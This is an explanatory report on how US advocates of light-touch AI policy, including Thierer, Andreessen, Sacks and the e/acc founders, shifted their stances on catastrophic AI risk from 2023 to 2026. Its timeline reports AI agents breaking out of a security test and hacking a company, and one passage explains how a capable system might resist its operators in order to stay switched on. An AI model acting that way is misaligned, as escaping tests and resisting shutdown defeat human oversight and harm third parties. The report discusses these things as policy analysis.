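# How advocates of light-touch AI policy changed their positions on catastrophic risk, 2023–2026

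## Who argues for light-touch AI policy, and what counts as a change of position

Advocates of light-touch AI policy think governments should write few rules for artificial intelligence in advance and should rely on existing law, enforced after harm occurs. The best-known advocates are in the United States, at free-market think tanks, at venture capital firms and in an online movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. In 2023, many of them dismissed public warnings from researchers and company heads that AI might end human life. By 2026, several of them backed federal plans that combine deregulation with national-security testing of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day.

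Some of that may be a real change of position, but a person can support a test without expecting a catastrophe. One of the movement's main theorists had written an exception for catastrophes into his doctrine years before ChatGPT existed. Catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, is also broader than extinction risk, the risk that AI ends human life or permanently takes power out of human hands. Many people who accept that catastrophic risk is real dismiss extinction risk.

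### Think tanks, investors and accelerationists

The think tanks supply most of the theory. Four recur in the American debate: the R Street Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute in Washington, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in Virginia, and the Abundance Institute, a younger Utah nonprofit that promotes new technologies. Much of the argument goes back to one policy analyst, Adam Thierer. Mercatus published his *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Cato published his *Evasive Entrepreneurs* (2020), which Mercatus recommends in an explainer favouring light-touch regulation. R Street published his *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). When three institutes make the same point, it may therefore come from the same person. Publishing his books also does not commit Cato or Mercatus to a position on extinction.

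Venture investors have their own money in technology companies. Marc Andreessen co-founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and David Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures and co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. Both also have access to the White House. Sacks served as President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and in March 2026 Trump made him co-chair of the president's science and technology council. Fox Business reported that he was to keep his duties as czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*), and CBS News dates his departure from that job to May (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Andreessen sits on the same council, Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. Basu describes the agenda Sacks helped build as moving fast, clearing away regulatory barriers, and treating China, not catastrophic risk, as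 the overriding threat.

Accelerationists treat faster technological progress as a goal in itself. Their online movement is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. One of its founders, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and started the AI company Extropic. He posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* published his name in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the movement's core claim is that the only ethical course is to push technology forward almost regardless of the consequences. Adams and Hoffman (2024), in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, introduced him as someone who thinks AI "doomers", people who expect disaster from AI, are wrong and are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

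The groups overlap. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among the technology figures who took notice of e/acc, some of whom added the label to their online profiles. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Andreessen calling Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism".

Their reasons differ enough, though, that the same news should affect their positions differently. Sacks told CBS News that if American companies pause, Chinese ones will pull ahead. Verdon talked to Reason about decentralisation and a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the constitutional right to bear arms. He seems more worried about who controls AI than about which country leads. Thierer's argument is about the burden of proof, and later claims that someone changed position often depend on it.

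### Permissionless innovation and its exception

Thierer started from what he called the permission question, which is whether the makers of a new technology must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy it. The precautionary principle requires approval until the makers can prove that the technology will do no harm. Permissionless innovation allows experiments by default, deals with problems as they appear, and requires anyone who wants a restriction to make the case for it.

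His reason is that the benefits a ban prevents are hard to see. He pointed out that commercial use of the internet was off limits until 1989. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that commercial email on ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, could get the university into trouble with government agencies. Nobody could count the benefits lost to that rule, because the online shops and search engines it held back did not exist yet.

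Even in 2014, the default of allowing new inventions had an exception for a "compelling case" that an invention would seriously harm society. In the 2016 second edition of the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer described what such a case would look like.

| Harm that may justify precaution | Harm that generally does not |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Physical | Psychological |
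| Immediate | Distant, or with no clear date |
| Irreversible | Reversible |
| Catastrophic | Trivial |

For the left-hand column, he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle", which calls for at least light precaution, but only in unmistakable worst cases. He gave uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments restrict on these grounds. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* gives another example, flying drones directly above airport runways.

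Some AI risks meet this test much better than others. If a model can already find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a hospital, the harm is physical and near, and people can recognize it without accepting a theory. A future system that escapes its developers' control and can't be switched off would be about as catastrophic and hard to reverse as any harm could be. But nobody can say when that might happen, and experts disagree about how likely it is, so it does poorly on two of the five conditions. An advocate can therefore dismiss warnings about loss of control in 2023 and support tests for hacking ability in 2026 while applying the same rule, because the evidence about what models can do changed in between.

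Thierer's wording varies on whether a threat must be highly probable to justify precaution. The table in the book and *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (Thierer 2019) include this condition. The book's running text and *The Precautionary Principle* (Thierer 2022) include only the other conditions, that the threat be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The difference matters because requiring high probability rules out, from the start, the many arguments for taking extinction seriously that rest on the size of the loss even if its probability is low.

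The exception is also broader than the slogan suggests. In 2019 Thierer reserved outright bans for the most severe cases, and he called it imprudent to ban all new AI for fear of a "Terminator scenario". He found permit systems, such as American regulators' review of new medicines and aircraft, "somewhat easier to justify" because they delay a product without ruling it out. (This is in some tension with his book, where he blamed the review of medicines and medical devices for scaring off investors.) In his June 2023 R Street study, he rejected both a pause in AI development and a global regulator, but accepted that "some degree" of precautionary regulation might be necessary against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

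The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thierer quotes in that study, had already made the main objection, that nobody can proceed by trial and error with existential risks. Waiting until harm is immediate does little damage if dangerous AI causes small accidents first, but if the first unmistakable sign is the disaster, Thierer's condition that harm be immediate is met only once it is too late to act. Thierer replied that sweeping restrictions carry existential risks of their own, because they deprive society of technologies that could reduce other dangers. The disagreement then depends on a factual question, whether AI will give usable warning.

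Sacks has published no test of this kind, but he has described a looser one. In a June 2026 interview covered by Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said, "We're open to evidence," and that something should happen if there was actually a problem.

Advocates of light-touch policy change their position if they loosen the conditions of the exception, for instance by accepting rules against a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate or put a date on. Invoking the exception under its existing conditions doesn't count as a change.

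### Three questions to put to any statement

Someone who calls catastrophic risk from AI absurd in one year and plausible in another has changed a belief, which is what most people mean by a change of mind.

A change of position may concern misuse, loss of control, or both. Misuse is harm that people cause with the help of an AI system, such as a criminal gang using a model to break into a bank. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The two require different evidence, and a person can accept that one is serious while dismissing the other as science fiction.

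People in this debate differ over which government measures are acceptable. The mildest is research funding, which binds no developer. Under voluntary testing, a company lets officials test its model for dangerous abilities. Disclosure laws require the company to publish or report what it knows, and audits have an outsider check it. Licensing is the strictest measure, because nobody may develop or release a model without government permission. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers.

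An advocate's support for a mild measure does not show where they stand on a severe one. A think tank that opposed licensing in 2023 and supports voluntary testing in 2026 may have held both views all along. The level of government also matters, because an advocate may accept a disclosure rule from Congress but oppose the same rule in a state legislature.

The Trump administration's position on AI policy measures shifted without a change in its stated belief about catastrophic risk. Basu reports that in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered oversight of frontier models before release, a departure from the doctrine Sacks had helped to build. Sacks and industry leaders objected that a 90-day review was far too long, and Trump weakened the plan. In September, Trump was still dismissing fears of AI catastrophe as a "hoax".

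Sacks came to accept that AI posed a serious danger of misuse, but he hardly changed his position on the wider claim of catastrophic risk. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) recounts in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In June 2026 he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", but said in the same interview that he saw "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe that would justify government intervention, Fox Business reported. By September he was telling CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic", that making AI safe was the companies' job, and that the risks were manageable.

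This report covers what people said, because their private beliefs are not on the public record. A presidential adviser or an investor in an election year may have reasons to say more or less than he thinks. The best evidence that someone changed position is a different answer to the same question about a similar proposal at a later date. A disagreement between two authors at one institute is weaker evidence of change, because the institute may never have had a single view.

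### Terms that recur

**CBRN** stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The worry in AI policy is that a model could help someone without expert training make or use such a weapon, for example by finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. This is a form of misuse. Governments already restrict many of the materials used in these weapons, so an opponent of AI regulation can treat testing models for CBRN risks as an extension of ordinary security policy.

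**Preemption** means that federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, this happens when a state law conflicts with a valid federal statute or when Congress bars the states from legislating on a subject at all. An AI developer could then face one set of rules instead of as many as fifty. But Congress can replace the state laws with strict rules, weak rules or none, so support for preemption is not by itself evidence of how a person views risk.

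**Rules made in advance** require a developer to take steps such as testing a model, filing a report or waiting for approval before anything has gone wrong. **Liability after harm** leaves the developer free to act but makes it pay if someone gets hurt. Light-touch advocates prefer liability because, they argue, advance rules burden everyone to prevent harms that may never come. But liability does too little to deter very large accidents, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

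### Timeline

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order with reporting duties above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models.
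- **January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order in his first week in office.
- **July 2025:** The White House releases its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 federal policy initiatives by Fox Business's count.
- **August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, those that can perform many kinds of task, begin to apply.
- **October 2025:** Sacks accuses Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to bend regulation in the company's favour, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.
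- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order aimed at preempting state AI laws.
- **March 2026:** The White House unveils a national AI policy framework.
- **May 2026:** The Mythos model prompts the White House to consider reviewing frontier models before release.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break out of a security test and hack into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident described in Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*.
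- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development, and Trump dismisses fears of catastrophe.

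## The dismissal of extinction warnings in 2023

### Two letters and a magazine article

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI labs to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter's signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

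In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent people signed it, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

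Unlike the pause letter, the May statement did not propose a specific measure, so a person could accept one and reject the other. Altman, for example, signed only the statement.

Opponents often responded instead to a third text, a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for two decades. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little. He wanted governments to be ready to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Marc Andreessen and Adam Thierer both brought up the airstrikes. Thierer added that they might involve nuclear weapons, whereas Yudkowsky had written that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban.

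### Andreessen's category error

Andreessen replied on 6 June, a week after the statement. He told the *Stratechery* podcast that he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, began with the benefits. Intelligence improves almost everything people do, he argued, and AI will add to human intelligence. He then put the fear down to moral panic, of the kind that had greeted electric light and cars, though he granted that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. He also argued that some of the people calling for regulation stood to profit from it. His case against extinction itself is short:

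1. Animals and people fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it.
2. AI has no such history. It is mathematics and code, on computers that people build, own and control.
3. AI therefore has no wants or goals, and it will no more come alive and try to kill anyone than a toaster will.

He called the fear of a murderous AI a "category error", the mistake of crediting a thing with a property that its kind cannot have, as in asking what a number weighs. He also called the warnings unscientific, and asked what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone.

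The third step is the weak point, because a system can pursue a goal without wanting anything. A chess program with no desire to win still gives up a queen or blocks its opponent's escape, because it picks moves by their effect on the result. If a much more capable system chose actions in the world the same way, it might resist its operators without hating them or being alive, since staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom had made this argument at book length in 2014, but Andreessen argued against the version in films, in which a machine develops "a mind of its own".

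Andreessen could have rejected the extinction warnings for lack of evidence. The chatbots of early 2023 mostly answered one request at a time, and there was little evidence that any of them could carry out a long plan. Better machines could overturn that objection. But if the fear is a category error, as he claimed, nothing a machine does can count in its favour, so his own position fails the test of falsifiability that he set for his opponents. His question about the danger zone was still a good one, and the people issuing warnings had no agreed test to offer in mid-2023.

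The category-error claim does not apply to misuse, because a model needs no motives of its own when a terrorist uses it to design a weapon. Andreessen dealt with bad actors separately, as the last of his five risks.

The essayist Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that Andreessen kept changing his description of AI. Andreessen promised every child an "infinitely compassionate" tutor, then a few pages later described AI as only code. He could answer that "compassionate" describes the tutor's behaviour, not its feelings, but "dangerous" can describe behaviour too, so comparing AI to a toaster would no longer rule out danger. Jacobs also complained that Andreessen treated Yudkowsky as typical of AI's critics.

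Other investors were divided. Within about a week, Point Nine, a venture firm that was itself investing in AI start-ups, published a rejoinder to Andreessen titled *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. The rejoinder agreed completely with his list of benefits but disagreed with the rest of his argument.

Andreessen kept to his position. In a podcast later in June, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he and Casado discussed why the free market should decide the future of AI.

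### The moral charge in the manifesto

In October, Andreessen (2023) argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowdown in AI would lead to deaths, because AI could prevent many common causes of death. He called deaths that the delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He offered no new argument that AI is safe.

In his manifesto, Andreessen also listed "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He wanted to abandon the precautionary principle entirely, without the exception for catastrophes that Thierer, another strong critic of the principle, had kept.

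Delay does have a cost, and people who call for a pause should count it. But Andreessen counted only that side. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a six-month pause costs one million lives through later medical advances. About eight billion people are alive, so the pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{8{,}000}.$$

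A six-month pause might not achieve even that much, but that is a question of probability, and Andreessen gave no probabilities. His charge of murder holds only if the chance that a pause would avert extinction is practically zero. His only support for that was the June essay, whose argument rests on the category error.

### Thierer on the costs of global control

In his R Street study, also from June 2023, Thierer asked whether global control of AI could work, and whether it might create a bigger danger than the one it was supposed to remove. His argument does not depend on what machines are. He wanted to keep the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, and called loose use of it a form of "threat inflation".

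Thierer looked for a concrete proposal in the work of Bostrom, which he called the most important on the subject. Bostrom had listed five ways to control a dangerous technology: stop dangerous information from spreading, restrict access to materials, deter attackers, assess risks more carefully, and set up surveillance that could stop an attack in progress. Thierer saw some merit in restricting materials, deterrence and better risk assessment, at least for armed robots. He rejected mass surveillance because a world body would need to watch every laboratory in real time. He argued that governments would not allow this, and that if they did, the result could be a repressive global state.

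His more practical objection was that limits on computing power would fail because data and computing power are easy to get and have endless harmless uses. Inspectors can track uranium and centrifuges because those are hard to get and have few uses. Governments were also buying more computing power. In the month of the pause letter, Britain published a plan to "turbocharge growth" through AI, shortly after announcing £900 million for research computing, including a supercomputer for large AI models.

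Treaties also had a poor record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to make them. More than 30 countries, including the United States, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against landmines.

Thierer's alternatives were mostly voluntary. He wanted governments to keep talking, as Washington and Moscow did over their Cold War hotline, and professional bodies to write safety standards. He also suggested an international organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might audit AI systems and give seals of approval to developers who follow good practice. He admitted that a call for more dialogue "sounds like a clichéd and unsatisfying solution", and it is a weak one against a developer who declines to take part.

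This is a better argument than Andreessen's, because it holds even if AI is dangerous. The part about computing power is the least convincing. Thierer relied on a 2016 article to claim that people could do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. By 2023 that was true of small models, but training a system like OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies could supply. Thierer himself described how the Biden administration was restricting China's access to such chips, so at least one government thought it could limit computing power.

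His evidence on treaties is also mixed. He reported that the number of nuclear weapons in the world had fallen from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but said that nobody could tell how much of the decline was due to international efforts. Some treaties do some good even though some states cheat on them.

He closed by citing the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end within the century unless the world united under one government. No world government appeared, and humanity survived. The failed prediction is a fair warning against panic, but it proves little about the odds of extinction, because if Russell had been right, nobody would have been left to record it.

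Thierer did not estimate how likely extinction was. His argument also concerns global control, and most of it does not apply to milder national rules. For example, a law that makes American companies report their test results does not require worldwide surveillance.

Andreessen questioned the motives of people who warned of extinction and compared them to California's cults. Thierer, by contrast, discussed AI with Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, on a panel at Brookings (2023) that September.

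### The physics of e/acc

Effective accelerationism is older than both letters. The New Atlantis reports that Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the reasoning behind it, which starts from physics.

The founders of effective accelerationism argued that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up, that living things are matter that does this well, and that intelligence helps life find more energy. They saw companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones. They wanted to help speed up this process until it reached what they called the "technocapital singularity".

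Their argument against regulation uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they put it this way: the average fitness of a population, $\bar{w}$, changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} \propto \operatorname{Var}(w)$$

A population whose members are all alike cannot adapt. The founders argued that regulators reduce variety because they work from simple models of a society too complex to model, and that heavy regulation therefore slows progress.

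The ethical conclusion does not follow from the physics. Even if the universe favours some outcome, people may have good reason to resist it. A reader commenting on the post gave the example of a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe", the founders' phrase for what their movement follows. The use of Fisher's theorem also has a gap. Variety helps a population adapt as long as some members survive the failed experiments, but extinction leaves no survivors.

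The founders also did not deny that AI might replace people. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay in living bodies. They said it would have to move into machines to reach the stars. They told worried readers that an intelligence without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones, but gave no evidence. Even if this were true, humans could still lose out to a conscious machine.

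Andreessen said in his essay that AI is safe because evolution never shaped it, whereas the founders expected competition to select the systems best at gaining resources. Such selection could produce machines that protect themselves without anyone intending it. Andreessen nevertheless put both founders at the top of the manifesto's reading list. All three opposed slowing AI down, but they disagreed on why it was safe and whether humans needed to stay in charge.

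### What they conceded about weapons and terrorism

| | Weapons and military use | Terrorism and crime | Restrictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | AI will make war less deadly | AI will make both easier | Existing law |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | Military strength depends on technology | No concession | None |
| Thierer, June 2023 | Autonomous weapons could be catastrophic | Terrorist groups will ignore treaties | Some advance rules for autonomous weapons; narrow export controls; some treaties |
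| e/acc founders, July 2022 | Not discussed | Not discussed | None |

In June 2023, Andreessen accepted the last of the five AI risks he discussed, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. He argued that most of what they might do is already a crime, and that governments and companies should use AI to defend against it. Later support for government work against AI-assisted cyberattacks would therefore be a small change in his position. Accepting that a system could escape its operators' control would be a larger change, because he would have to give up his claim that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error.

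He made no concessions about war, and expected AI advisers to help commanders make better decisions and so avoid needless deaths. Jacobs replied that governments at war often want to kill large numbers of people, and that better advice would help them do it.

Thierer conceded the most, with conditions. He accepted export controls only on narrow classes of AI hardware and software, and only against countries with clearly hostile intent. He found that intent easier to judge for Iran or North Korea than for China. He also accepted that the United States might have to act alone, or with one ally, against a clear and immediate threat to national security. His example was Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably made by the United States and Israel, that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He feared that a similar attack could start a wider conflict.

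None of them proposed that the government test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Thierer came closest, with his voluntary audits.

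## The claim that risk warnings serve regulatory capture

In May 2023, three weeks before Andreessen published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Opponents of regulation saw a market leader asking the government to protect it from competitors. They called this regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it governs.

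The charge combines three claims:

- The people who warn of catastrophe do not believe their own warnings.
- The rules they want would favour established companies, whatever anyone's motive.
- The rules would therefore be bad.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. An economist might think that Altman is sincere, that the licence he proposed would still help OpenAI, and that it is worth having anyway.

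### Stigler's licences and Yandle's bootleggers

The theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that existing firms in a politically powerful industry do better with rules that keep newcomers out than with cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share. He noted that the federal board that regulated airlines had not let in one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight grew.

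Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. He fitted an equation of this form:

$$W = a + bF + cR + dH$$

Here $W$ is a state's weight limit, $F$ the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, $R$ the average length of a rail journey for freight, and $H$ the share of roads with a good surface. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, and railways objected less to trucks where freight travelled far. As Stigler expected, both factors raised the limit, and so did good roads. For four-wheel trucks, the three factors explained about half of the variation between states. But Stigler included road quality because the general public cared about damage to highways, so even in his own example the industry did not get everything it wanted from the rule. An essay in ProMarket lists the phrase "as a rule" as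 the first weakness of his article because it is too sweeping.

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained why such rules win public support. In the 1970s, he reviewed proposed regulations for a White House council and expected companies to welcome his help in removing costly ones. Some of their representatives feared he would succeed. He compared these companies to the bootleggers who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close.

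The Baptists in Yandle's theory are sincere, so applying it to AI doesn't require anyone to be lying about the risk, although people who use the theory often add that accusation. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen described the AI company heads who asked for regulation as bootleggers, and said that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably one too. That standard is much too broad, because most experts on any danger are paid to study it. It would also apply to an investor in AI start-ups who argues against regulation.

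### The accusations, from Altman to Anthropic

The agency Altman proposed could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he wanted both licensing and testing before release. He also said oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* calls this a marked contrast with earlier technology leaders.

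According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. The companies did not all want the same thing. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on how the technology is used. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, wanted a cabinet-level body. He also warned that heavy rules could keep out small companies while achieving little, so he shared the worry about capture but did not oppose regulation.

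The venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave a talk on regulatory capture that September at a summit run by the *All-In* podcast. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, describes him getting the audience to shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Gurley quoted Stigler and talked about Tropos Networks, a company his firm had invested in, whose equipment could provide free wireless internet across a city centre. Hundreds of mayors were interested, he said, until Verizon and Comcast lobbied Pennsylvania's legislature for bills to protect their business, and other states followed. He then showed a headline about Altman's testimony. In his view, the leading AI companies were criticising open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because those models were their biggest threat.

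Two computer scientists made similar accusations in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's AI research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei by name of trying to capture the regulation of AI. He told the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving the lobbyists arguments to use. LeCun's account resembles Yandle's, with professors as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers.

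Sacks brought the charge into government in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on fear and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied within days that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

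The point about customers is weaker than it looks because Stigler's theory is about competitors. Start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models are its customers, but those that train their own models compete with it. The revenue threshold is a better answer because it exempts most of those competitors from the law's heaviest duties until they become large companies.

### Evidence on sincerity

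The accusation of insincerity is the weakest of the three claims. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and had an AI company to protect, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Bengio was a university professor, and Yudkowsky had been issuing warnings since long before AI was a significant industry.

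None of this proves that every executive is sincere, and people who believe in a danger can still use it to their advantage. Mollman reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told a reporter in March 2023 that releasing powerful models openly would be unwise because they could do great harm, but that competition was still a more important reason for OpenAI's secrecy than safety. Gurley was therefore partly right about open source.

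Companies' actions on particular bills are better evidence than their general statements about regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. People interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. The paper also notes that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted strict rules to protect its position would be unlikely to act this way.

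The record does not completely clear the companies, however. A company may support licensing requirements, which keep others out, while opposing a liability law, which exposes it to lawsuits. A chief executive who asks for regulation and then opposes the bills can also be accused of not really wanting regulation, but he could still be sincere about the danger.

People can also make the capture argument while accepting that AI is dangerous. Fortune's *Big Tech warns regulation stifles AI innovation* (2023) quotes a blog post whose author accepted that AI was an existential risk over decades. He still opposed regulation because he thought it would drive research abroad and favour the largest technology companies.

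### Who gains from a licence

The claim that rules favour established firms has much better support. Many compliance costs are about the same for a large company and a small one. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts that the economist Sam Peltzman found this pattern in areas where few people want to abolish the rules. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010.

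Capture can also happen without corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms, all of which are true of AI.

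It is less clear whether a licence would shut out many competitors at the frontier. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts outside the companies that develop general-purpose AI, and only three touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought that companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't turned their models into successful products. That reason soon became outdated. Another made the stronger point that such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Spending another $2 million on compliance would add 0.2% to that cost.

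The expert's point applies to paperwork but not to licensing, because an agency that can refuse a licence can stop even a company that has the billion dollars, as the airline board did. The outcome then depends on who influences the agency's decision, not on the size of the fee.

Exempting small developers deals with part of the problem. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, but added that they would still need "to comply with things". Legislators also have their own reasons to spare small companies. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that the government gave them more than their share. When it rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest 3.8%. SB 53's revenue threshold similarly favors smaller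 companies.

However, exempting small companies does little to protect open-source models. Llama 2, one of the leading open models in 2023, came from Meta, a company far above any likely threshold. Meta cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a rule that makes developers responsible for later uses would be much harder on Meta than on OpenAI, which runs its models on its own computers. Stigler observed that industries try to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. Ng and LeCun worried that open models would be suppressed in this way, and their complaint would still apply if a law exempted every start-up.

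### When a rule that helps incumbents is still worth having

A rule that helps large companies can still be good. Drug testing favours large manufacturers, but it also keeps dangerous medicines off the market. *Law Proofing the Future* applies Stigler's theory to AI but rejects the idea that all regulation is "futile or malign". Judging a rule requires comparing the harm it prevents with the competition it removes. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance of mass deaths may accept a licence that leaves three companies in the market, while someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will see only the lost competition.

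The argument that regulatory capture leads to bad policy therefore depends on a separate judgement about risk. Readers can easily miss this when an advocate goes straight from a company's lobbying to the conclusion that the public will suffer.

Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring an outcome against the public interest that industry influence brought about. By this definition, Sacks would have needed to show that a law Anthropic backed made the public worse off, not just that Anthropic might gain from it.

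Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also covers companies that lobby for rules that are too weak, or for none. Most of the experts they interviewed were more concerned about this than about excessive regulation. One example was the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues also warned against that conclusion. The study relies on 17 interviews, so it is better evidence of what informed outsiders feared in early 2024 than of what companies were doing.

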